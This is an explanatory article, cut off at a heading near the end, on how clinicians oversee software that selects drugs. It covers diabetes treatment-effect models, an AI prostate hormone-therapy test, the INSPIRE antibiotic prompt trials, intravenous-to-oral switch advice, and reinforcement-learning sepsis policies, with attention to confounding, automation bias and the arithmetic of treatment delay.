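# Clinician oversight of AI that selects drugs for individual patients

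## How software chooses a drug and how a wrong choice delays treatment

Drug-selection software takes facts about a patient, such as age, diagnosis, test results and current medicines, and returns a drug, a dose or a ranked list of drugs. Doctors use it in varied fields, such as infection, diabetes, depression and cancer. Most of these programs are advisory systems, which recommend a drug and leave the order to a clinician (here meaning a doctor, nurse or pharmacist). In a few places software now issues the prescription, and some devices give a drug or change its dose without a person acting each time.

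A wrong choice can harm the patient directly, through an allergic reaction or an overdose. It can also delay effective treatment, which means treatment with a drug that works for this patient's condition. The patient takes a drug that does little while the disease continues. Treatment delay is the time from when effective treatment could have started to when it did, even if the patient promptly received another drug. Delay is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens on the day of the mistake. Whether a clinician's check protects the patient depends partly on what the software computes.

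### Five ways to pick a drug

The simplest method is for programmers to turn a treatment guideline into if-then rules, such as "if the patient has this infection and a penicillin allergy, offer that antibiotic." A clinician can read the rule and see which fact triggered it. But guidelines often don't narrow the options to one drug. Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025) point out in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing* that current guidance treats several classes of drug as appropriate for most people with type 2 diabetes.

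A risk model estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome within a set period. British general practices use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should start a statin. The model does not calculate how the statin would affect that person. The decision to treat because the risk is high comes from the doctor or the guideline.

A treatment-effect model estimates the outcome under each available drug and compares them. Dennis and colleagues built theirs from 100,107 occasions on which patients in England started one of five classes of diabetes drug. It predicts HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over the past few months, one year after the start of each drug. In outline, the prediction for a patient on drug *d* is

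predicted HbA1c = g(z) + h_d(x)

Here z stands for facts such as smoking and ethnicity, which shift the prediction by the same amount whichever drug the patient takes. The nine facts in x, including age, sex, weight for height and kidney function, have a separate set of curves for each drug. Subtracting the prediction for drug B from the prediction for drug A cancels g(z), so only h_A(x) − h_B(x) affects the choice. Dennis and colleagues call the z facts prognostic and the x facts predictive.

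Other software uses patient records to learn a treatment policy, which is a rule for what to give at each stage of an illness. *Applications of AI in Predicting Drug Responses for Type 2 Diabetes* (Garg, Kitchen and colleagues, 2025) lists one built on the records of 189,520 patients.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate their advice as text. They can recommend drug A over drug B without first estimating how the patient would fare on each, even if the answer quotes figures for both.

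### Who will do badly, and who will do better on another drug

Three invented patients show the difference between predicting risk and predicting benefit. The first has a 40% chance of a serious complication on drug A and 39% on drug B. The second has 12% on A and 4% on B. The third has 12% on A and 20% on B. A risk model developed on people taking A would rank the first patient highest, even though the choice of drug barely changes her risk. It would give the second and third the same score, although B is safer for the second and A is safer for the third.

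Estimating the missing column is hard because the records show only how each patient did on the drug they took. Comparing patients who took A with different patients who took B can mislead, because doctors often give stronger drugs to sicker patients. In the invented figures below, the strong drug works better for both severely and mildly ill patients but looks worse overall.

| Deaths | Strong drug | Weak drug |
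|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Statisticians call this confounding by indication. A model can compare patients who were equally ill only if the records include severity, and adding more patients does not make up for missing severity data.

Models in use have this flaw. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) applies PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model from New Zealand developed on more than 400,000 people, to a hypothetical woman. She smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure drugs, and her predicted five-year risk is 11%. If the entry for the drugs is changed to "no", her predicted risk falls to 8%. This is not a reason to stop the drugs, because the most likely explanation is that past high blood pressure,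 which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe them and raised the risk.

A model that leaves out treatment can still underestimate the risk patients would face without it. An algorithm for pneumonia gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because they had done well after receiving intensive care in hospital. Its developers had meant low-risk patients to be treated at home. According to van Geloven and colleagues, QRISK3 has a milder form of the same defect because some people in its development data started statins during follow-up, so a low score can partly reflect the effect of future treatment.

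Records can support a comparison of drugs if the model's other inputs account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, if none of those inputs is a consequence of the treatment, and if the way patients entered the data does not bias the comparison. Modellers usually choose inputs for predictive accuracy instead. Statistical adjustment reduces bias, but it depends on the right variables having been measured, and *Stroma, Stress and Mitotic Control in Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 paper on candidate tumour markers, states that it cannot recreate randomisation. In a randomised trial, chance assigns the drug, so the severity of a patient's illness does not affect which drug they receive. The paper adds that a test of benefit must show a treatment interaction, meaning that the drug makes a larger difference in one group of patients than in another, and not only that one group has worse outcomes.

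### A test of benefit on randomised data

Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer often also get androgen deprivation therapy, drugs that suppress male hormones. On average the drugs reduce the cancer's spread, but they also cause side effects such as hot flushes, muscle loss and thinning bones. Most men given radiotherapy alone never develop distant spread. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) built software to identify the men who benefit from the drugs.

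The researchers first trained a neural network to describe tissue, using more than 2.5 million small image patches from biopsy slides and no information about the patients' outcomes. They then used a second model to link those image features and clinical data to outcomes in 2,024 men from two trials, one in which every man received the hormone drugs and one in which none did. The second model produced a score for how much the drugs should help, and the researchers counted roughly the top third of scores as positive.

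That training step compared men across different trials, so on its own it would prove little. The stronger evidence came from the next step, when the team locked the model and two statisticians employed by Artera, the company behind the test, ran it on RTOG 9408, a trial not used in training. RTOG 9408 had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or radiotherapy plus four months of hormone drugs. Of these men, 1,594 had usable slides, and half of those had been followed for about 15 years or more.

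| Distant spread by 15 years | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Test-positive (543 men) | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| Test-negative (1,051 men) | 7.4% | 6.9% |

Doctors would need to treat about ten test-positive men to prevent one case of spread. Among test-negative men, the benefit was half a percentage point, with a confidence interval from a small harm to a benefit of 3.7 points. The treatment effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.01 for interaction).

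This is good evidence, better than most drug-selecting software has, but it has limits. Spratt and colleagues reported in their preprint that the test did not separate men who would live longer with the drugs from men who would not. They attributed this to 78% of the deaths having causes other than prostate cancer. They also had too few African American men to check the test's performance in that group. The trial took place when radiation doses were lower, and the hormone drugs may add less benefit at modern doses.

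*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports the decisions doctors and patients made before and after the test for 200 men in Australia. Of the 74 men who had planned to take the drugs, 52 dropped them after the test. Of the 126 who had not planned to take them, 3 decided to do so. Surprisingly, 17 of the 30 men who tested positive went without the drugs. The test report also gave each man's ten-year risk of spread, and 12 of the 13 whose risk was under 3% declined the drugs.

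They may well have been right. If the drugs cut the risk by about two-thirds, as they did for test-positive men in RTOG 9408, a man whose risk starts at 2.5% gains less than two percentage points and has four months of side effects. A sensible decision considers both the relative benefit and the starting risk. The Australian trial has no control group and no cancer outcomes yet, and it ran in partnership with Artera. It shows that the test changes decisions, but not whether the new decisions are better.

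### From a wrong drug to lost time

Suppose software picks a diabetes drug that will barely work for a particular woman. She starts it and feels no different. HbA1c changes slowly, so a blood test in the second week would show little. One trial that Dennis and colleagues used measured the response after three to four months, and in their general-practice data they took the reading closest to twelve months. When a high result comes back, her doctor has to work out whether the drug failed, she missed doses or the disease progressed before switching her to another class. Most of the delay between the first prescription and the start of a drug that works passes before anyone suspects a problem.

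The length of each step depends on the illness. With a severe infection, the whole sequence takes days. With prostate cancer, there may be no useful switch to another drug, because the hormone drugs accompany a course of radiotherapy and spread can take years to show. False alarms also cause delays. *When AI Gets it Wrong* (Alsayed, 2026) notes that software that flags a safe drug combination as dangerous may lead a clinician to withhold or change a treatment that was working.

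A little arithmetic shows when a review by a clinician shortens the delay. Let *p* be the chance that the software picks a wrong drug and *D* the delay a wrong drug causes. Without review, the expected delay is

pD

Now let a clinician check every choice before it takes effect. Every patient waits a time *r* for the check. The reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and the errors that slip through still cost *D* each. The expected delay becomes

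r + p(1 − c)D

Subtracting one from the other, review saves pcD − r. It shortens the average delay only if *r* is smaller than *pcD*.

In a hypothetical example, the software chooses the wrong drug for 20% of patients, and each wrong choice delays treatment by 10 days. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each review takes half a day. The average delay is 0.2 × 10 = 2 days without review and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.3 days with it. Review would shorten the average delay as long as it took less than 1.2 days. If the software's error rate falls to 4%, the average delay is 0.4 days without review and 0.66 days with it, because the half-day review adds more delay than it prevents.

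Reviewers also sometimes override correct choices. If they overrode 5% of the correct choices, and each of these overrides delayed treatment by the full 10 days, the average delay in the first example would rise by 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 days, and the time saved would fall from 0.7 days to 0.3.

The formula counts only time, so it leaves out the harm that reviewers prevent. Stopping one drug that would have caused a fatal allergic reaction justifies many half-day waits. An average also treats all days alike, although half a day is trivial in diabetes and can be decisive in sepsis.

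### Measuring the software and the reviewer

The software's stated confidence can serve as *p* only if the software has good calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. Of all the drugs it presents as 90% likely to work, about nine in ten should work. The same check applies to predicted amounts. Dennis and colleagues compared their model's predicted differences between drugs with the differences observed in three randomised trials, and the two matched well.

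A well-calibrated model can still bring only a small benefit. In English records, patients who happened to get the model's first choice had an HbA1c 5.0 to 5.3 mmol/mol lower at the end of the year than similar patients who did not. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by Dennis, reports a gain of 1.9 to 2.4 mmol/mol in the trials, where patients had started from lower values. The review calls for a randomised trial in which some practices use the model and others do not.

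Developers often report an agreement rate instead, the share of cases in which the software and a clinician make the same choice. This rate is easy to measure but gives little evidence of who is right. English doctors had started patients on the diabetes model's preferred drug 15.2% of the time, less than the 20% expected from choosing at random among five classes. The doctors may have chosen badly, or they may have been weighing cost, side effects and heart disease, which a ranking by blood sugar leaves out. Mori and colleagues add that two or more classes were about equally good for 76.4% of prescriptions.

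A high agreement rate can also be uninformative. In the Australian prostate trial, the final decision agreed with the test for 85.5% of men. Only 25 of the 200 men chose the drugs, so a test that returned "no benefit" for everyone would have matched 87.5% of the same decisions. Among men who tested positive, agreement was 43%.

Agreement is also less informative when the clinician sees the software's choice first, because the clinician may be deferring to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion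 was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

If those two figures replace *c* in the first invented example, the average delay is about 1.6 days at the very experienced readers' rate. At the inexperienced readers' rate it is 2.1 days, slightly longer than with no review. The figures show how far *c* can fall, but they are not estimates of it for any prescribing system, because reading mammograms is different from choosing drugs and an error rate of 12 in 40 after ten perfect answers is artificial.

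Evidence from settings closer to prescribing is more favourable to clinicians but more limited. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Asking clinicians how sceptical they are is therefore a poor way to find *c*. Measuring it requires planting errors, or finding real ones, and counting how often clinicians accept them.

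### From advice to automatic administration

The amount of protection also depends on where the clinician stands in the sequence.

| Arrangement | What the software or device does | If no clinician acts | When a clinician can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory system | Recommends a drug | No order exists | While writing the order |
| Prior review | Prepares a decision for approval | The decision waits | Before it takes effect |
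| Autonomous prescribing | Issues a prescription that no clinician has reviewed | The patient gets the drug | Afterwards |
| Automatic administration | Gives the drug or changes its dose | The drug enters the body | From alarms, logs and the patient's condition |

A busy or absent clinician makes patients wait under prior review and leaves errors uncorrected under autonomous prescribing. Retrospective review means checking decisions afterwards, either all of them or a sample. It removes the wait *r*, and an error it catches delays treatment only by the time *t* until the check. The expected delay is p[(1 − c)D + ct]. With the first set of invented numbers and a check of every prescription after one day, this is 0.92 days, compared with 1.3 days under prior review. However, all the patients given a wrong drug will have started taking it before the check, which may be acceptable for a mild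 cream but is not for a drug that can stop the heart.

A clinician may override the software at any of these steps by rejecting or changing what it recommended or ordered. The software can also escalate a case, which means it stops and passes the case to a clinician, usually when some measure of confidence falls below a threshold. It can also abstain, giving no recommendation because it has no sound basis for one.

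*c* may fall as automation rises, because people who seldom make the decision lose track of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites interviews in intensive care that suggest this happens, but reports few studies of the problem and no systematic test of it over time.

### What "poorly understood" can mean

The diabetes model is a published equation that a person could work through by hand. People who object to letting a poorly understood system prescribe may be thinking of opaque models, such as the prostate test. Tissue features, including some that the network learned in training, account for more than 86% of that test's prediction, and a pathologist looking at the slide cannot confirm that the score is right. Opacity lowers *c* because the reviewer can judge only whether the answer looks plausible. An opaque model's answer can still be right, and the prostate test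 has stronger randomised evidence behind it than many rules that anyone can read.

A model can also be easy to understand and still have unknown limits of use. Dennis and colleagues left semaglutide out of their diabetes model because they had only 679 suitable cases, so the model cannot rank that drug. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives a more worrying example in its summary of a related Artera product, which uses biopsy images to estimate a man's ten-year risk of his cancer spreading. In the "low" category, the observed risk was 2.9% for men who were not African American and 9.0% for African American men. The study included only 72 African American men, so the second figure is uncertain, and nobody knows yet how far "low" can be relied on for them.

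A clinician may also misread a correct output. An English study of more than 17 million adults found a lower hazard of death from covid-19 among current smokers, in a model that also included lung disease, which smoking causes. The researchers warned against reading the figure as an effect of smoking. Van Geloven and colleagues recount that policy-makers in France nearly left smokers out of the measures to shield vulnerable people. The FDA lists incorrect interpretation by healthcare providers among the main risks of the Artera product, which is authorised for prognosis but not for predicting benefit from hormone drugs. A doctor who sees "high risk" there and concludes that the drugs will help has mistaken an accurate prognosis for a prediction of benefit.

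## Antibiotics in hospital

### Choosing before the laboratory result

A patient admitted with pneumonia usually gets an antibiotic within hours, before the laboratory can identify the cause. The laboratory has to grow bacteria from the patient's blood or sputum, identify the species and test which drugs work against it. This takes four days or more, according to the registry entry for a Taiwanese trial, ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024). In the US hospitals covered by Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, half of the patients had their first dose within one to three hours, depending on the infection, while cultures that grew a resistant organism took four to five days on average.

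Empiric treatment is treatment that starts before the culture result arrives. Doctors can start a standard drug, which kills the usual causes, or a broad-spectrum drug, which also covers bacteria such as *Pseudomonas* and MRSA, a *Staphylococcus* that resists many common antibiotics. If the patient has a resistant organism and gets the standard drug, effective treatment may not start until the culture result arrives or the patient visibly worsens.

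It is hard to say how many deaths ineffective antibiotics cause, because researchers cannot ethically assign patients at random to a drug known not to work. The evidence comes from patient records, and some of the most striking concerns *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, a hospital bacterium naturally resistant to many antibiotics. *What Drives Mortality in S. maltophilia Bloodstream Infections* describes 43 patients at one hospital, who started treatment a median of four days into the infection. Sixteen died within 30 days. Patients who received a drug active against the bacterium had an 86% lower hazard of death, with a confidence interval from 12% to 98%. *Risk factors and outcomes associated with difficult-to-treat resistance in Stenotrophomonas maltophilia* covers 101 patients, mostly in intensive care, among whom appropriate treatment was associated with about 99% lower odds of death.

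No antibiotic is likely to be that effective. Patients who die early never get the right drug, so the difference in deaths partly reflects who lived long enough to be treated. The study of 43 patients also found fewer deaths with courses of 14 to 21 days (none of 9) than with courses of 7 to 13 days (5 of 15), but someone who dies on day ten cannot complete a 14-day course. Neither study isolates the effect of the first dose. An ineffective antibiotic very probably raises mortality in severe infection, but these studies cannot show by how much, and the effect is presumably smaller in milder illness.

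Giving everyone a broad-spectrum drug does harm too. About half of the patients admitted with pneumonia in the US already get one unnecessarily, according to estimates cited by Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*. Even a few days' exposure raises a patient's risk of a later resistant infection and of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that can follow antibiotics. Overuse also makes resistant infections more common in other people. These infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the US, according to official figures quoted in NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025).

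A broad-spectrum drug can also be ineffective against the bacterium causing an infection. *S. maltophilia* resists carbapenems, which are among the broadest antibiotics. At the hospital with 101 patients, its incidence rose sevenfold between 2017 and 2023, as carbapenem use also rose.

### The INSPIRE prompt

INSPIRE is a group of four trials at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the US. The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals, 59 in the trials on pneumonia and urinary infections and 92 in the trials on skin and abdominal infections. Half the hospitals continued their usual efforts to limit antibiotics. The other half added a prompt in the software that doctors use to order drugs, along with extra teaching and reports on each clinician's prescribing.

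The prompt can appear only after a doctor orders a broad-spectrum drug for one of these infections, outside intensive care and within 72 hours of admission. The software then estimates the patient's risk of the organism the drug is meant to cover. This is MRSA for vancomycin, *Pseudomonas* for cefepime, and a group of bacteria that destroy or resist most related drugs for a carbapenem. If the risk is under 10%, a threshold set by an expert panel, the prompt recommends a standard drug and lets the doctor switch to it with one click. For pneumonia, the standard drug is ceftriaxone.

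The estimate comes from a decision tree. For pneumonia, the researchers started with the records of 199,903 past patients. An algorithm split them by the question that best separated those who had the resistant organism from those who did not, then split each group again with another question. A new patient's answers lead to a group of similar past patients, and the estimate is the share of that group who had the organism. If 60 of 5,000 such patients had MRSA (an invented example), the new patient's risk is 1.2%. The candidate questions covered more than 50 facts, including past resistant infections, recent antibiotics, admission blood tests and how often the hospital's own cultures grew the organism.

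The tree used only HCA's own records, so a resistant culture from another hospital would be missing. Doctors could override the prompt. In a conference talk on the abdominal trial, Gohil (2024) listed the reasons they could choose: a positive culture from an outside hospital, an allergy, a need for intensive care, a dangerously low white-cell count or "other".

The doctor chooses first and the software gives feedback afterwards, which makes the doctor less likely to just adopt the software's choice and keeps the delay to seconds. Under 2% of the pneumonia patients classed as low-risk had a resistant organism. If each patient with a resistant organism lost 4.5 days on a standard drug, the average delay across all low-risk patients would be at most 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09 days, or about two hours. A separate review that held up every first dose for longer than that would add more delay than it removed,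 even if it caught every error.

This is AI only in a modest sense. An algorithm learned the trees from data, but statisticians have built trees like these for decades, and the rest is an if-then rule. The software predicts resistance but doesn't estimate how the patient would fare on each drug. Unlike the chatbots that some doctors now consult about antibiotics, it cannot discuss a case. Its simplicity may have helped its adoption. More ambitious antibiotic tools have largely failed to enter clinical practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence for improving decision making in bacterial infection management*, a review accepted for publication in December 2025. The review attributes this to narrow tasks, poor fit with clinicians' work and weak evaluation.

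### What the prompts changed

Use of broad-spectrum drugs fell in all four trials compared with the hospitals without prompts. The figures below, from CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, count days of treatment, so a patient on two such drugs for one day counts as two days.

| Infection | Reduction in first three days | Reduction after day three |
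|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 28% | 22% |
| Urinary | 17% | 11% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 28% | 23% |
| Abdominal | 35% | 23% |

The right-hand column comes from the team's July 2025 analysis of the rest of the hospital stay for 413,901 patients. Between 79% and 94% of the broad-spectrum drugs that patients received had been started in the first three days, and 65% to 84% of the early reduction lasted until discharge. Doctors tend to continue the drugs they start, so an unsuitable first choice is likely to persist as well.

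Doctors in the pneumonia trial usually rejected the prompt, switching only 591 of the 4,718 patients whose orders triggered it (12.5%) to a standard drug. Most of the reduction came earlier, when doctors first chose a drug. They began with a broad-spectrum drug in 26.1% of patients, against 35.5% in the comparison hospitals, a gap of about 2,150 patients. The prompts may have taught doctors how rare resistance was, and the teaching and feedback probably helped. Gohil and colleagues argue that prescribing fell too quickly for education alone to explain it, but the trial cannot separate these effects, so a hospital that installs only the pop-up may not see the same 28% reduction.

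Some doctors who overrode the software will have had information it lacked, but so few low-risk patients had resistant infections that most of those kept on a broad-spectrum drug probably did not need it. Unnecessary overrides are the opposite of automation bias. They do not delay effective treatment, because the broader drug usually works too, but they expose patients to side effects and add to resistance.

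The doctor who signed the order remained responsible for it. Gohil and colleagues suggest that writing the low estimated risk into the patient's record reassured doctors that they could defend choosing a standard drug even if a resistant organism grew later.

### Whether narrower drugs were safe

In the pneumonia trial, 6.7% of patients in the hospitals that used prompts moved to intensive care, against 6.9% in the others. Fewer patients in the hospitals with prompts needed a change from a standard to a broad-spectrum drug (10.8% against 11.9%). The length of hospital stays did not differ significantly.

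The results for the other infections are less reassuring than the summaries suggest. For the skin trial, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection*, decided in advance to accept a hazard ratio for transfer to intensive care of up to 1.1, meaning a rate 10% higher. The result was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.31, according to CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections*. The researchers reported "no evidence of inferiority", but the trial did not show that the prompts met the limit. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025), the hazard ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.23. The paper calls that result indeterminate, yet concludes that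 the prompts worked "without increasing ICU transfers".

The pneumonia and skin trials also left out patients who went to intensive care within two calendar days of admission, some of whom may have deteriorated because the first drug failed. In the pneumonia trial, the results barely changed when the researchers added back patients who went to intensive care after the first day.

The trial supports the policy for pneumonia patients as a group, but it could not have detected serious harm to the few who got the wrong drug. After adjusting for the trend in the comparison hospitals, about 2,400 fewer patients received a broad-spectrum drug. If 2% of them had a resistant organism, fewer than 50 of the 22,782 patients got the wrong drug. If half of those 50 had needed intensive care as a result, the overall transfer rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

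Patients with cancer are a harder test because many have weakened immunity. In a 2026 analysis of 36,861 such patients from the four trials, Gohil and colleagues found that the prompts reduced broad-spectrum use by 17% to 27%. Transfers to intensive care and deaths were similar with and without prompts. Among patients with pneumonia, 184 of 2,431 died in the prompt hospitals and 165 of 2,427 in the others. Few patients had severely low white-cell counts, so the evidence for them is limited. Risk also varied considerably among cancer patients labeled "low risk". Fewer than 2% of those with pneumonia grew *Pseudomonas*, but up to 9% of those with urinary infections grew resistant bacteria of the kinds that carbapenems are meant to cover.

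### Advice on switching from a drip to tablets

Many patients who start antibiotics through a drip can change to tablets once they improve, but doctors are often slow to switch them. In England, 19% of patients stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria to switch, according to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*. Switching sooner can shorten hospital stays and prevent bloodstream infections from the catheter.

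A British study, *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), tested AI advice on this decision. Forty-two clinicians from 23 hospitals each reviewed 12 written cases. In every case a patient was receiving intravenous antibiotics, and the clinician had to decide whether to switch. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the usual information either alone or with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

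Clinicians made many of the same decisions with and without the AI, and took the same amount of time. The researchers report that clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice, but the abstract gives no figure for how often they did. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, the research group's own account, says this challenges concerns about over-reliance and automation bias. The study is too small to settle whether those concerns are justified. If the groups were equal, about 21 clinicians saw each case with advice and 21 without. Two wrong decisions without advice and six with it could easily be due to chance, though a real difference of that size would be serious.

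The participants may also have been unusually good at spotting errors. A third specialised in infectious diseases, and the team recruited through personal contacts and the British Infection Association's mailing list. Participants in the earlier experiment, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, and a tired junior doctor on a night shift might do no better.

Clinicians used the explanations only 9% of the time when they were available. This low use limits how much explanations, which are often proposed as the remedy for an opaque model, can help reviewers.

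Where the advice had a statistically detectable effect, it made clinicians less likely to switch. The odds of switching with the AI were about an eighth of the odds without it (confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.03 to 0.50). In interviews, participants described a culture of caution, which fits with following advice to continue intravenous treatment. This caution is useful if the patient is unstable. But a tool built to encourage timely switching could prolong intravenous treatment if doctors follow its advice mainly when that advice is to wait.

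### Predicting resistance a day sooner

The Taiwanese trial tested software designed to shorten the laboratory delay. Many laboratories identify bacteria with a mass spectrometer, which produces a pattern of molecular weights characteristic of each species. The software, developed at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, uses the same pattern to predict which antibiotics the bacteria will resist, about a day before the standard test gives a result. The laboratory still has to grow the bacteria first, so the software cannot guide the first dose.

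Effective treatment a day sooner could matter for someone with *S. maltophilia* in the blood, but the trial, as registered, was not designed to show whether the tool saves lives. ISRCTN lists a target of 400 prescribers, whom the researchers would randomly assign to work with or without the software. The main outcome was the prescribers' confidence in their antibiotic choices, which they would rate in questionnaires on days 3, 5, 7 and 14 of treatment. The other outcomes, such as satisfaction, were also questionnaire ratings. Survival was not an outcome, and the entry does not mention *S. maltophilia*. A doctor can feel more confident in a wrong prediction, so higher ratings would not show that patients received effective treatment sooner.

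A trial of survival would need far more patients with this infection than one hospital is likely to see. *The Other Face of Stenotrophomonas maltophilia in Hospitalized Patients*, a study from Saudi Arabia, found that 37.9% died within 30 days. Reliably detecting a fall from 38% to 28% would take about 340 patients in each group. The Saudi hospital had 436 eligible patients in 22 years, and the Taiwanese trial enrolled for only six months. Any survival difference in the Taiwanese trial would therefore need confirmation in a trial that randomised patients and counted deaths as a planned outcome.

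The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* found that studies of AI for antibiotic prescribing suggest it could be useful but do not establish that it benefits patients.

### The checks a hospital already has

A microbiological culture is the most valuable safeguard because its result does not depend on the doctor's judgment or the software's recommendation. But results take days, and clinicians do not always take a culture. Among the cancer patients in INSPIRE, clinicians took cultures from 90% of those with pneumonia but only 71% of those with abdominal infections.

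A scheduled review gives doctors a chance to act on the result. UK guidance tells them to consider each day, after the first 48 hours, whether to switch a patient from intravenous to oral treatment (*Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*). A review does not guarantee a switch, however. In *Introduction of a multidisciplinary tool to switch from IV to oral antibiotics*, Ahearn, Stone and Law (2024) checked ten patients at a hospital in Oldham who had been on a drip for at least 48 hours. A clinician had reviewed all ten within the past day, but nobody had used the formal checklist, and six were still on the drip although they met the criteria to switch.

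Clinicians may be more likely to follow a pharmacist's advice than a pop-up. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which clinicians accepted 78% of pharmacists' recommendations. The INSPIRE pneumonia prompt changed 12.5% of orders, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the decisions were different. Pharmacists have limited time, and software could help by showing them which patients to see first.

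Nurses provide another check by measuring temperature, pulse and blood pressure through the day. If a patient on the wrong antibiotic gets worse before the culture results come back, the hospital can change the drug or move the patient to intensive care within hours. Someone taking the same drug at home may have no culture in progress and nobody watching for signs that it has failed.

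## Fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Antibiotics act on the infection, but in the meantime blood pressure can fall so far that the organs get too little blood. Doctors raise blood pressure with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels. Some patients later need diuretics to remove excess fluid (*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 2026). Intensive care doctors revisit these choices every few hours, often for days.

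A culture eventually shows whether an antibiotic suited the infection, but no test shows afterwards how much fluid a patient needed. Guidelines recommend at least 30 mL per kilogram in the first three hours of septic shock, or about two litres for a person weighing 70 kg. The evidence for that figure is weak and practice varies, according to *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a 2025 trial protocol. Starting vasopressors before all the fluid has gone in raises blood pressure sooner, but *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, found that doing this for every patient does not improve survival. Some patients may still benefit. This uncertainty leaves room for software that fits the treatment to the patient, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the software has chosen well.

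How soon a dosing error becomes visible depends on the treatment. Vasopressors act almost at once, so if the dose is too small, the monitor shows low blood pressure within minutes. The harm from too much fluid builds up over days and is hard to trace to one decision.

### Learning a policy from past patients

The best-known sepsis model is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US teaching hospital and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, they assigned the patient to one of 750 states (groups of patients with similar measurements) and the treatment to one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. Each patient scored +100 if alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

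The records show how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. Leaving out a small discount for later outcomes, the value of treatment *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the share of past patients who moved from *s* to *s′* after that treatment, and V(s′) is the average final score of a patient in *s′* who gets the best available treatment from then on. The algorithm starts with a guess at the policy, calculates V, switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q, and repeats until the policy stops changing. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns a sequence of decisions from a reward that may come only at the end.

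Suppose, among patients in the same state, 60% of those who got more fluid moved to a state worth 80 and the rest to a state worth 20. The value of more fluid is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. If 70% of those who got a vasopressor moved to the better state, its value is 62 and the policy selects the vasopressor. But confounding by indication can distort these percentages, and the error then carries into the value of every state that leads to that starting state.

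*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, describes a worse version of this problem. Their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm had almost no untreated patients to compare them with and rated minimal treatment higher. The policies were also unstable. When the researchers re-sorted the same patients into 100 groups from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatments.

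### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

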